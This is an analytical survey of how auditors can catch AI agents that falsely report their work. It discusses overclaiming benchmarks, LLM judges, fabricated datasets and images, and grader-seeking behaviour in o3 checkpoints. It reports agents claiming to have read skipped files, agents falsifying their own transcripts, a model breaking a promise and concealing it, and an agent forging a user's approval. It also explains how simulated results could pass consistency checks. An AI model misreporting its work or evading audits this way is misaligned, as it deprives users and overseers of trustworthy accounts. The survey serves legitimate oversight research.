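Extra evidence usually helped, but a longer transcript didn't always improve the verdict. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the full transcript, and both judges in *MCAIR* did about as well or better with only the last 30%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier part may distract a judge with irrelevant errors and drafts.

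The judges in *AJ-Bench* gained more from being able to look at the result themselves. Even so, an F1 of 0.77 isn't high, since a judge that called every run a success would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. A stronger model can also make up for having no tools, as Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 just by reading the runs.

Judges may do better if they are told whether the task succeeded. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its reviewer models struggled to work this out from a transcript, so CAISI began to give them the outcome. The models also spotted unintended solutions much more reliably when they knew the intended one. Smyth and colleagues similarly simplified the judge's task by giving it a list of the files the agent had never opened.

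The judge's instructions matter too. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and produced 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, such as those where the agent skipped an eligibility check before a refund, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct run. A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B that was given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

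But the judge that checked every step was poor at noticing false statements in the agent's reply. Mohammadi added an invented claim to 50 otherwise correct runs, and the judge caught only nine. In one run where it missed the claim, the reply ended by saying that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though nothing else in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and approved the run.

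The same weakness appeared in a set of 60 unscripted runs by a real agent. A program that checked the rules and the outcome found problems in 13 runs, and the judge that saw every step missed seven of those. In all seven, the agent had only looked up the order, but its reply read as if it had resolved the case. The judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 11 of the 13. However, it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs in which the program had found no problem, while the judge that saw every step flagged four.

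An auditor could therefore give the judge a second task of listing each claim in the report and looking for tool output that supports it. Mohammadi did not test a separate check like this, so it is still unknown how many of the invented claims it would catch.

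## Whether a capable fabricator could pass the checks

An auditor with the transcripts could have disproved most of the false reports described so far. Claude Opus 5, for example, claimed to have read all 221 files but did nothing to hide that it had skipped 46 of them. If most false reports are this careless, ordinary checks will expose them, and the main difficulty is getting someone to run them.

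The opposing view is that we know about these cases because they were easy to catch. Smyth and colleagues counted an overclaim only if the agent's own transcript contradicted it, so an agent that had altered its transcript to match its report would have counted as honest. Most human fraud probably goes undetected too. Crone cites one analysis in which journals had retracted fewer than one in 10,000 psychology articles for misconduct, and another in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct. The gap is large enough to suggest this even though the first figure counts articles and the second counts people.

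People who hold this view also expect agents to get better at fabricating work as they become more capable overall. The classifier in *TAB-AUDIT*, for example, caught far fewer of the papers fabricated by GPT-5.2 than of those fabricated by the older GPT-4o.

Forged images are also hard to detect. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026), Luo, Tang and colleagues used an OpenAI image generator to alter 52 published images so that each appeared to show a different result. They mixed the forgeries with the originals and showed them to 24 researchers with doctorates, who were right 50.5% of the time. The researchers called 38.5% of the forgeries fake, and the same share of the originals. The best of three commercial detectors had an AUROC of 0.79. Luo, Tang and colleagues had discarded their failed forgeries, so the results show what a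 persistent forger can achieve, not how often a first attempt would pass. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a similar survey of 250 scientists, in which experts judged microscope images correctly 40–51% of the time.

An agent that can fabricate well won't necessarily do so. In tests by Lee and colleagues, newer models made fewer false claims than older ones from the same developer. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming, neither of which requires an agent to plan a deception. Training may reward reports that look finished, because the grader can't tell whether the agent did the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, and so never had to learn the difference between finishing and claiming to finish.

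The first explanation is more worrying for an auditor. If training rewards whatever passes the grader, grading transcripts could train agents either to do the work or to produce transcripts that look right, perhaps depending on which is easier.

### Inventing data before and after the tests were known

The most direct evidence comes from Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They had GPT-4o invent data for three fictional clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. The model produced 12 datasets, which failed 103 of 304 forensic tests (34%). The researchers list these flaws among the most notable:

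| Flaw in the first 12 datasets | Times found |
|---|---|
| Patients' names did not match their gender | 12 |
| First visits took place on weekends | 12 |
| Study variables had almost no correlation with each other | 12 |
| Patients' ages were miscalculated | 9 |
| Last digits followed repetitive patterns | 7 |
| Values had a suspicious distribution | 6 |
| Values lacked the expected uniformity | 4 |

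The researchers then built a custom version of the model to avoid the flaws they had found, and used it to invent 12 more datasets. These failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the 12 passed as authentic. The researchers report 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the number of failed tests actually fell by 86%.

Honest datasets might have done no better. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, 12 honest datasets would fail about 15 of the 304 tests. Each dataset faced about 25 tests, so an honest one would have a 27% chance of passing them all. About three of the 12 would therefore pass every test.

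A false-alarm rate of 5% is probably too high for some of the tests, though. An honest dataset should almost never fail a check of names against gender, for example. Someone would have to run the same tests on real datasets to find out how close the second set came to real data.

The study gave the fabricator a large advantage, because people improved the data just after running the tests and then ran the same tests again. A test kept out of the design process would have shown whether the data had become more realistic in general or had only lost the known flaws. However, the researchers made the data with GPT-4o in November 2024, and current models are much more capable.

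The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* examines an earlier invented trial, which compared two kinds of corneal transplant. A quick script found seven flaws in the data, including the lack of any missing values and too many patients aged exactly 17. A fabricator who read the list could correct all seven. But better data wouldn't supply the study registry entry, written procedures and data backup that the post says an investigator would find missing.

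### What the fabricator doesn't know

A fabricator can more easily imitate features of real data that it knows about. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models summary statistics for 1,000 real hip-fracture patients in Japan, such as the average and standard deviation of each measurement. They asked each model to invent 1,000 patients to match. The aim was to make practice data for researchers, not to deceive anyone. The team asked for plausible relationships between the measurements but didn't supply the real correlations.

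Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages and standard deviations almost exactly. But all three models got some of the correlations badly wrong.

| Correlation between | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Ability to manage daily tasks on admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
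| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

In Claude's dataset, 24 patients had also received more rehabilitation than their time in hospital allowed, even under a generous daily limit. Each model made only one dataset, so the results can't show which model is best at this.

An auditor could use such errors to catch an invented dataset, but only if the dataset has enough patients and there is real data to compare it with. With 1,000 patients, Gemini's correlation of 0.84 is clearly different from the real 0.73. With only 30, correlations in samples of real patients would typically range from about 0.50 to 0.86, so Gemini's would pass.

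A fabricator with access to similar real data could copy the correlations too. The data in LaCour and Green's canvassing study looked just like an older survey with random noise added, and data made that way would keep many of the older survey's correlations.

Fabricators also tend to exaggerate the result they want. Crone compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. The median was 0.95 in papers retracted for fraud and 0.57 in similar papers, even though the retracted papers passed GRIM about as often. A fabricator could avoid this sign by inventing a smaller effect. That takes no extra work, but it makes the result less impressive, which weakens the reason to fabricate it.

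### Making it as costly to pass as to do the work

These results fit the general principle that a check works only when passing it takes as much effort as doing the work. An agent can write "I read every file" whether it opened one file or all of them. Smyth and colleagues note that as tasks become harder or more tedious, completing them takes more effort, while claiming to have completed them still takes little. *Scientific slop* (Greenbaum, 2026) makes a related point about science, that plausibility is all that remains when verification becomes too demanding.

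Penalties can make up for a low cost of faking, at least in theory. Suppose the work costs w, a convincing fake costs f, the auditor exposes a fake with probability q, and the fabricator then pays a penalty L. Faking is cheaper on average when

f + q × L < w.

If an experiment takes 100 hours of computing, a fake takes one hour and the auditor exposes 10% of fakes, the penalty has to be equivalent to at least 990 hours of computing to deter faking. A survey organisation can withhold an interviewer's pay, but an agent isn't paid. Its developer could penalise false reports during training, but a company that merely uses the agent may have no influence over its training. Such a company is better off choosing checks that take a lot of work to fake.

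Consistency checks and statistical tests usually take little effort to pass. Asking for the individual results behind each average exposes many fabricators, though an agent can simulate those results too. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them.

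Suppose an agent reports that a model got about 80% of 500 questions right in each of five runs, but it never ran the model. Instead, it simulated a right or wrong answer to every question in every run, with some questions harder than others, and calculated its scores from those answers. The simulated results would pass several checks at once:

- Every score comes from a whole number of correct answers, so it passes GRIM.
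- Accuracy, precision and recall come from the same set of answers, so they fit together.
- The scores vary by chance between runs, and with a realistic mix of easy and hard questions they vary by a realistic amount, so they pass a variance test.

The auditor can still catch the agent by running the model on 20 of the questions, chosen at random. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 60%, and that on a second attempt it gets the same result (right or wrong) for 95% of questions. An honest agent's table would match the new results on about 19 questions, while the simulated table would match on only about 11 because its answers have no connection to the model's. If the auditor requires at least 16 matches, the honest table has a 99.7% chance of passing and the simulated one about a 2% chance.

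A fabricator that could guess which questions the model tends to get wrong would do better than this. But to match as reliably as an honest agent, it would have to do the work it claimed to have done and find out how the model answers each question.

The table below applies the same principle to each method.

| Method | What the check assumes | When a fabricator can meet it cheaply | What makes it hold |
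|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | The agent made up its totals and averages separately | It simulates individual results and calculates the rest | Nothing in the numbers alone; the auditor has to repeat some of the results |
| Statistical signatures | The agent doesn't know what real data look like | It knows the tests or has similar real data to copy | Comparison with real data and relationships the agent hasn't seen |
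| Tracing claims to records | Only the reported work could have produced the record | It can write or edit the record | Records that someone else keeps, traced back to the original input |
| End-state checks | The condition is true only if the agent did the task | It knows the condition and can satisfy it with a shortcut | A hidden condition that covers the whole task |
| Re-performance | An invented result will differ from a repeated one | It can predict the result, or knows which claims the auditor will repeat | Random selection after the agent has submitted its report |
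| Planted defects | The agent has to read the material to find the defect | It can find the defect with a simple search | Hidden defects that only a careful reader would notice |
| LLM judges | A false account looks different from a true one | The judge sees only the agent's account | Access to independent records and the finished work |

Judges that see only the report are especially easy to fool. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers with no experiments behind them, and that reviewers asked to detect fabrication did barely better than chance.

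Re-performance is a weaker check when the result is already well known. An agent that claims to have repeated a famous experiment can report a number close to the published one without running anything, and the auditor's own run may well produce a similar number even though the agent's report is false. Re-performance is a much better test when nobody could have predicted the result.

### Records the agent can't change

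A record's value as evidence depends on who can write to it. A results file that the agent created is part of its account, just as LaCour's data file was part of his. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that misattributed and fabricated numbers need different remedies. Having a program copy each number into the paper would stop a careless agent from choosing the wrong row, but it would not stop an agent from filling the results file with invented numbers.

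The same applies to transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, according to the discussion in Smyth and colleagues' paper. An auditor can therefore rely on a transcript only if the agent can't alter the software that records it or the place where it is stored. Signed receipts meet this condition as long as the agent can't get the key or change the program that issues them.

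Other organisations also keep useful records. If an agent claims to have trained a model for 25 hours on rented computers, the bill should show those 25 hours. A matching bill doesn't prove that the training took place, because the agent could have run a meaningless program instead. But to produce the same bill, that program would have to use as much computing as the real experiment.

Even a record that the agent can't alter may take little effort to produce. Opening 221 files takes much less effort than reviewing them, so genuine receipts for opening them are only weak evidence of a review.

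Luo, Tang and colleagues want journals to ask for original, uncropped images and to check each file's metadata, such as when the picture was taken. That would make forgery harder, but the same person usually supplies both the original and published images, and as image generators improve, a forger may be able to invent both. A file that went straight from the microscope to an archive outside the researcher's control would be stronger evidence.

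### Claims that prove themselves and claims that can't be checked

An auditor can verify some results directly, without records of how the agent produced them. The clearest example is a mathematical proof that the agent writes in a formal language and a program checks, confirming that every step follows from the accepted axioms or from earlier steps. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the agent found the proof or whether it described its work honestly. The auditor still has to read the theorem statement and the assumptions, since the agent may have proved something weaker than it reported.

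Many simpler claims can be checked in the same way. If an agent reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. If it reports that a program crashes, it can supply the input that causes the crash. These checks confirm the result but not the work the agent says it did to find it, so an agent that reports finding the crash after testing 10,000 inputs may have tested only three.

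Most scientific results fall between a proof and an unsupported statement. Greenbaum gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in experiments. Greenbaum argues that checking becomes harder as AI systems start to form hypotheses, design experiments and publish on their own.

Claims of exhaustive or fruitless search, such as "I reviewed every file and found no serious flaws", are the hardest to verify. An agent that finds a flaw can show it to the auditor, but when an agent reports finding none, the auditor would have to repeat the whole search to be sure.

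A false claim of this kind may also go unnoticed for a long time because the conclusion is usually right. If only 5% of projects contain a serious flaw, an agent that reads nothing and always reports "no serious flaws" will be right 95% of the time. Its users could accept dozens of reports before one caused trouble. Planted defects help because they make "no serious flaws" the wrong answer, but each one tests only a small part of the material.

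An auditor can make the claim easier to check by asking for something the agent could produce only by reading the files. For example, the auditor could ask the agent to describe one specific decision in each of 221 files, then compare ten randomly chosen descriptions with the files. If the agent had skipped 46 files and invented their descriptions, the sample would have about a 91% chance of including at least one invented description.

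This check would work only if the agent couldn't guess the answer from the file's name or extract it with a simple program. A correct description also wouldn't show that the agent had looked for flaws. But the agent would have to do much of the reading to pass, while the auditor would need to read only ten files.

### How to settle the dispute

The dispute is hard to settle with existing evidence because few studies have tested a fabricator that was trying to avoid detection. To settle it, researchers would have to reward agents for false reports that nobody detects, then give auditors those reports along with honest ones from the same agents, without telling them which are false.

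Several studies come close to testing whether a capable fabricator could pass the checks. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* offered prizes to the psychologists whose invented data were hardest to detect, but it tested only human fabricators. Taloni and colleagues used a language model to invent data and designed the second set to pass the tests, but all 24 datasets were invented, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Jiang and colleagues had an agent write the papers, but it had no information about the reviewers and couldn't learn from their verdicts.

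*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of human auditors. For ten research projects, a human expert produced 22 runs, ten honest and 12 secretly sabotaged to reach a wrong conclusion. Auditors had the reports, the code and a log of the work, and could run experiments. After 90 minutes on each run, their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than chance. Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.74 and 0.73 without being able to run experiments, but their advantage over people is uncertain because there were so few projects.

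This result suggests that even a complete record will not expose every deception. But sabotage differs from reporting work that never happened. The expert in this study really ran experiments, so an auditor had to judge whether they were good ones. It is simpler to check whether an agent ran an experiment at all, and a log outside the agent's control should show that.

A better test would therefore give auditors different kinds of evidence. Some would see only the report, others would also see the agent's files, and others would have records that the agent couldn't alter and could repeat some of the work themselves. The agents would know in advance which kinds of check to expect. The researchers would measure false alarms, missed fabrications, and the cost of each audit.

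The test would need many false reports. Even if auditors caught all 50 false reports, up to about 6% of such reports could still get past them in the long run. Researchers would also be training an agent to do what developers want to prevent, so they would have to keep it away from ordinary users.

If auditors with independent records caught nearly all the false reports, while auditors with only the report and the agent's files missed most of them, the priority would be to keep records out of the agent's control. If capable agents also fooled auditors who had independent records, users would have to rely on repeating the work and on results that can be verified from the results alone, and treat any other claim as unverified.

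## Whether a failed check shows invention, error or a missing record

A failed check shows that a report doesn't match a record, but not why. People who study agents disagree about what to call the mismatch. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes pretending to have completed a task as a simple form of deception. Alfaqeeh and colleagues object to calling every failure fabrication because the word suggests that auditors should look for invented numbers. But most of the unsupported numbers these researchers found also appeared somewhere in the agent's files.

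Whether the cause of a false report matters depends on what the auditor has to decide. Some auditors would say it doesn't matter, since a user who relies on the report suffers the same harm regardless. Others would answer that a faulty tool, a careless agent and a deceptive one need different remedies.

### A test tool that ran no tests

In April 2026, a developer reported that GitHub's coding agent Copilot had claimed that all tests passed when it hadn't run any. The complaint is issue 4915 in microsoft/vscode-cmake-tools, the project behind a Microsoft add-on for building and testing software. Explyt, a company that sells its own coding agent, quotes the issue in a collection of similar complaints. The error arose as follows:

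1. Copilot asked the add-on to run a test by name, but no test had that name.
2. CTest, the program that runs the tests, found nothing to run. It returned exit code 0, the number that programs return when they succeed.
3. The add-on passed this on to Copilot as a success.
4. Copilot told the developer that all tests passed.

One of the project's maintainers explained that CTest returns 0 both when tests pass and when no tests match, so "the tool reports success and the agent can't tell the difference". The maintainers fixed the tool.

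Microsoft (2026) had described the tool in February as a way for Copilot to run tests and adjust the code until they pass. With this fault, Copilot could receive a success result without running any tests, and then stop adjusting the code.

CTest probably logged an error message saying that it found no tests. By default, it always does this but returns an error code only in one mode of use, according to Stefan Dinkelacker, who wrote an option to change how it handles missing tests. If the add-on didn't pass that message on, Copilot's transcript doesn't contradict its report, and the report was an honest error. If the add-on did pass it on, Copilot overlooked or ignored it. An auditor would need to see exactly what the tool returned to know which happened.

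Signed receipts wouldn't have caught the error unless they recorded the number of tests, because Copilot had made a real tool call and the tool had reported success. A simpler remedy is CTest's "--no-tests=error" option, which, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, makes CTest return a failure code when it finds no tests.

Explyt's other examples show how many different faults can produce a false report.

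| What the agent reported | What had happened | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| It had saved a file | The copy command failed without an error message | The tool, though the agent could have checked |
| A hardware test had passed | The user never gave permission to run it | An automatic summary of the session |
| It had saved and uploaded code changes | It wrote the commands as ordinary text, so the harness never ran them | The agent's tool calls |
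| The tests had passed | It never ran them | The agent |
| Its changes were still unsaved | It had just saved them correctly | The agent |

In the last case, the agent made its work look less complete than it was. An agent trying to look successful would have no reason to do that, so at least some false reports must come from confusion. These are individual users' complaints, so they can't establish how common each cause is.

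### Why agents report unfinished work when the tools function

Faulty tools can't explain the file reviews in OverclaimBench, because the tools worked and the agents' transcripts contradicted their reports. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which start with how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

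If training rewards reports that look finished, an agent that admits it stopped early may score lower than one that falsely claims to have read every file, so training would discourage honesty. Developers also often give one score to a whole attempt, so a false statement in an otherwise successful attempt can earn a reward too. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

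The other explanation is that the training tasks were too easy to distinguish agents that finished from agents that only claimed to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right instead, which worked as long as the coin was there. Similarly, an agent that had learned only to say it had finished would do well on easy tasks, and the difference would appear only when it had to read 240 mathematical proofs.

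Højmark and colleagues studied a third possibility, which they call reward-seeking, where a model learns to work out what its grader wants and then does that, even when its users or developers want something else. We would expect a different pattern of false reports under each explanation.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returned a misleading result | False reports cluster around particular tools, and some understate the work | Fixing the tool |
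| Training rewarded reports that looked successful | False reports are most common about work that graders couldn't check | Graders that compare the report with the transcript |
| The agent learned the wrong goal on easy tasks | False reports are rare on short tasks and common on tasks longer than those in training | Training on long tasks, with a reward for admitting gaps |
| The agent tries to please its grader | Reports change with what the agent believes the grader rewards | Graders that reward honesty, but perhaps only where the agent expects one |

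Smyth and colleagues found that smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. We would expect this if agents had learned the wrong goal on easy tasks, but also if training had rewarded false reports, because an agent that can easily finish a task has no need to falsely report that it did.

The GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews, although OpenAI had already begun to reward models for admitting that a task was impossible. That training may not carry over to tasks that an agent could have finished.

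The evidence is limited because Smyth and colleagues report only that the GPT-5.6 models came out later, not that they received the same training. We also can't tell whether the rate would have been higher without the training, because there is no version of the models that lacked it. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will work, because they think models are under pressure to appear finished throughout the later stages of training.

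### An experiment on what models believe about their graders

It is hard to tell whether a model is following its grader or its developers, because the two usually want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They did this with saved versions, called checkpoints, from the training of o3:

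1. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and academic papers. These described a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. They produced a second set of documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.
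4. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each was dishonest.

In the main task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the work. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
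|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. In one attempt, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It then broke its promise without telling the supervisor. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

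The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty removed most of the dishonesty. The checkpoint may already have been acting as if its graders rewarded only finished work.

Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any authority. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against each other in pairs over harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model's choices favored the grader more strongly as training went on, while its choices between the other three changed much less.

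These checkpoints had no safety training, so the experiment can't show how often released models behave like this. Breaking a promise also differs from reporting work that never happened. But the tendency may not be unique to o3, since OpenAI found that newer models also reasoned more about how they were being graded as their capabilities training continued.

If agents make false reports to please a grader, an auditor should get more honest reports by announcing that someone will check the transcripts. But the agents might be honest only when they expect a check, or they might alter the transcripts, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes about its graders, so that it behaves well wherever it expects to be graded.

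The experiment also suggests a practical definition of intent, based on whether an agent would have written a different report if it had believed its grader rewarded honesty. Researchers can test this by comparing many runs of a model, but an auditor can't determine it from a single false report.

### How often an accusation would be right

Before asking why a flagged report is false, an auditor has to know how likely it is to be false. The table applies the earlier hypothetical check, which catches 80% of false reports and flags 10% of true ones, to 1,000 reports. It compares a setting where 5% of reports are false with one where 55% are. The higher figure is close to the overall rate of misleading reports in OverclaimBench.

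| | 5% of reports false | 55% of reports false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 50 | 550 |
| False reports flagged | 40 | 440 |
| True reports | 950 | 450 |
| True reports flagged | 95 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 135 (30%) | 440 of 485 (91%) |

The same flag would be wrong 70% of the time in the first setting and 9% of the time in the second.

A flagged report is less likely to be a deliberate invention than to be false, because some false reports are honest errors. Suppose half of the false reports came from faulty tools or confusion, and the check caught these errors as often as it caught inventions. An auditor who treated every flag as invention would then be right in only 20 of 135 cases (15%) in the first setting, and in 220 of 485 (45%) in the second, where most reports are false.

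A second check can help separate false reports from true ones. If the auditor applied another check with the same accuracy to the 135 flagged reports in the first setting, it would flag about 32 of the 40 false ones and nine or ten of the 95 true ones. About 77% of the reports that failed both checks would be false. However, if the auditor counted only reports that failed both checks, it would miss 18 of the original 50 false reports, up from 10 with one check.

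This calculation works only if the checks' errors are independent. If an agent calculated a number correctly but never saved it, two different searches of its files would both fail to find it, so the second failed search would add almost no evidence that the agent invented the number.

Checks that trace numbers to their source also fail on many true numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled two samples by hand and found that 57% and 72% of the numbers their checker couldn't certify had a proper source.

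### Why the standard can differ for scientists and agents

A scientist accused of fraud may lose their career, and an investigation can take years. It would be reckless to make that accusation with a 30% chance of being right, or to base it on a statistical test that flags genuine data, as some tests did in Hartgerink's experiments. The federal rule on research misconduct also makes the person's state of mind part of the charge.

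Weak evidence is enough to justify a closer look at an agent, because an investigation can't ruin its career as it could a scientist's. An auditor can stop the agent, search everything it wrote and run it again without first proving anything. The auditor can also repeat the same task 20 times with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a scientist. If the false reports stop after someone repairs the test tool, the tool was probably the cause; otherwise, the auditor can look for another explanation.

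Rerunning the agent isn't enough by itself, because the new report may also be false. In the file reviews, a second attempt would have had about the same 55% chance of producing a misleading report as the first.

A wrong flag also has a cost, since the auditor may throw away sound work. Let p be the chance that a flagged report is false, h the harm from accepting a false report, and c the loss from discarding a true one. Discarding the report is better than accepting it when

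p × h > (1 − p) × c.

At the 30% precision above, discarding a flagged report makes sense only if accepting a false report would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as discarding a true one. At 91% precision, it makes sense even if accepting a false report would do only slightly more than a tenth as much harm as discarding a true one. A company might therefore discard a flagged security review in either case, but keep a flagged summary of meeting notes if few such summaries are false.

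Investigating a flagged report is often better than discarding it. Suppose a true report contains results that took 100 hours of computing. If 30% of flags are right, discarding every flagged report wastes an average of 70 hours per report, so it is worth spending up to 70 hours on an investigation that would determine whether the report is true. If 91% are right, it is worth spending only about nine. When false reports are rare, a larger share of flags are wrong, so an auditor should be more willing to spend time on each flag before rejecting the work.

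People put their names on work that agents have done, so if an auditor calls a number fabricated when the agent only failed to save it, the accusation may fall on the researcher who submitted the paper.

### Which decisions depend on intent

Whether to accept a report doesn't depend on the agent's intent. If Copilot ran no tests, the developer has no evidence that the code works, whether Copilot lied or a tool gave it a misleading result. The same applies to a security review that skipped 46 files. The auditor needs to know which work is missing and how much it matters, and can ask for that work without deciding why the agent left it out.

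Intent matters more when a developer decides whether and how to retrain the model. Retraining would be the wrong response to a faulty tool, and penalising an agent for repeating the tool's result could teach it to distrust accurate results. If the agent learned the wrong goal on easy tasks, the developer could add longer tasks and reward it for admitting gaps in its work. But if the agent is trying to please its grader, the developer also has to test how it behaves when it believes nobody will check.

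Intent also affects how much a user can trust the agent's later reports. The CTest error gives a user little reason to doubt Copilot's statements about which files it read. But if an agent hides skipped files whenever it expects nobody to look, the user has reason to doubt all of its unchecked claims.

An agent can be untrustworthy without intending to deceive. In one of Explyt's cases, a Claude Code agent wrote a message in the user's name that approved uploading its code, then tried to upload the code based on that approval. It may have invented the approval so that it could upload the code, or it may have mistakenly continued the conversation by writing the user's next message. Until someone finds and corrects the cause, the user shouldn't rely on that agent's account of what the user has approved.
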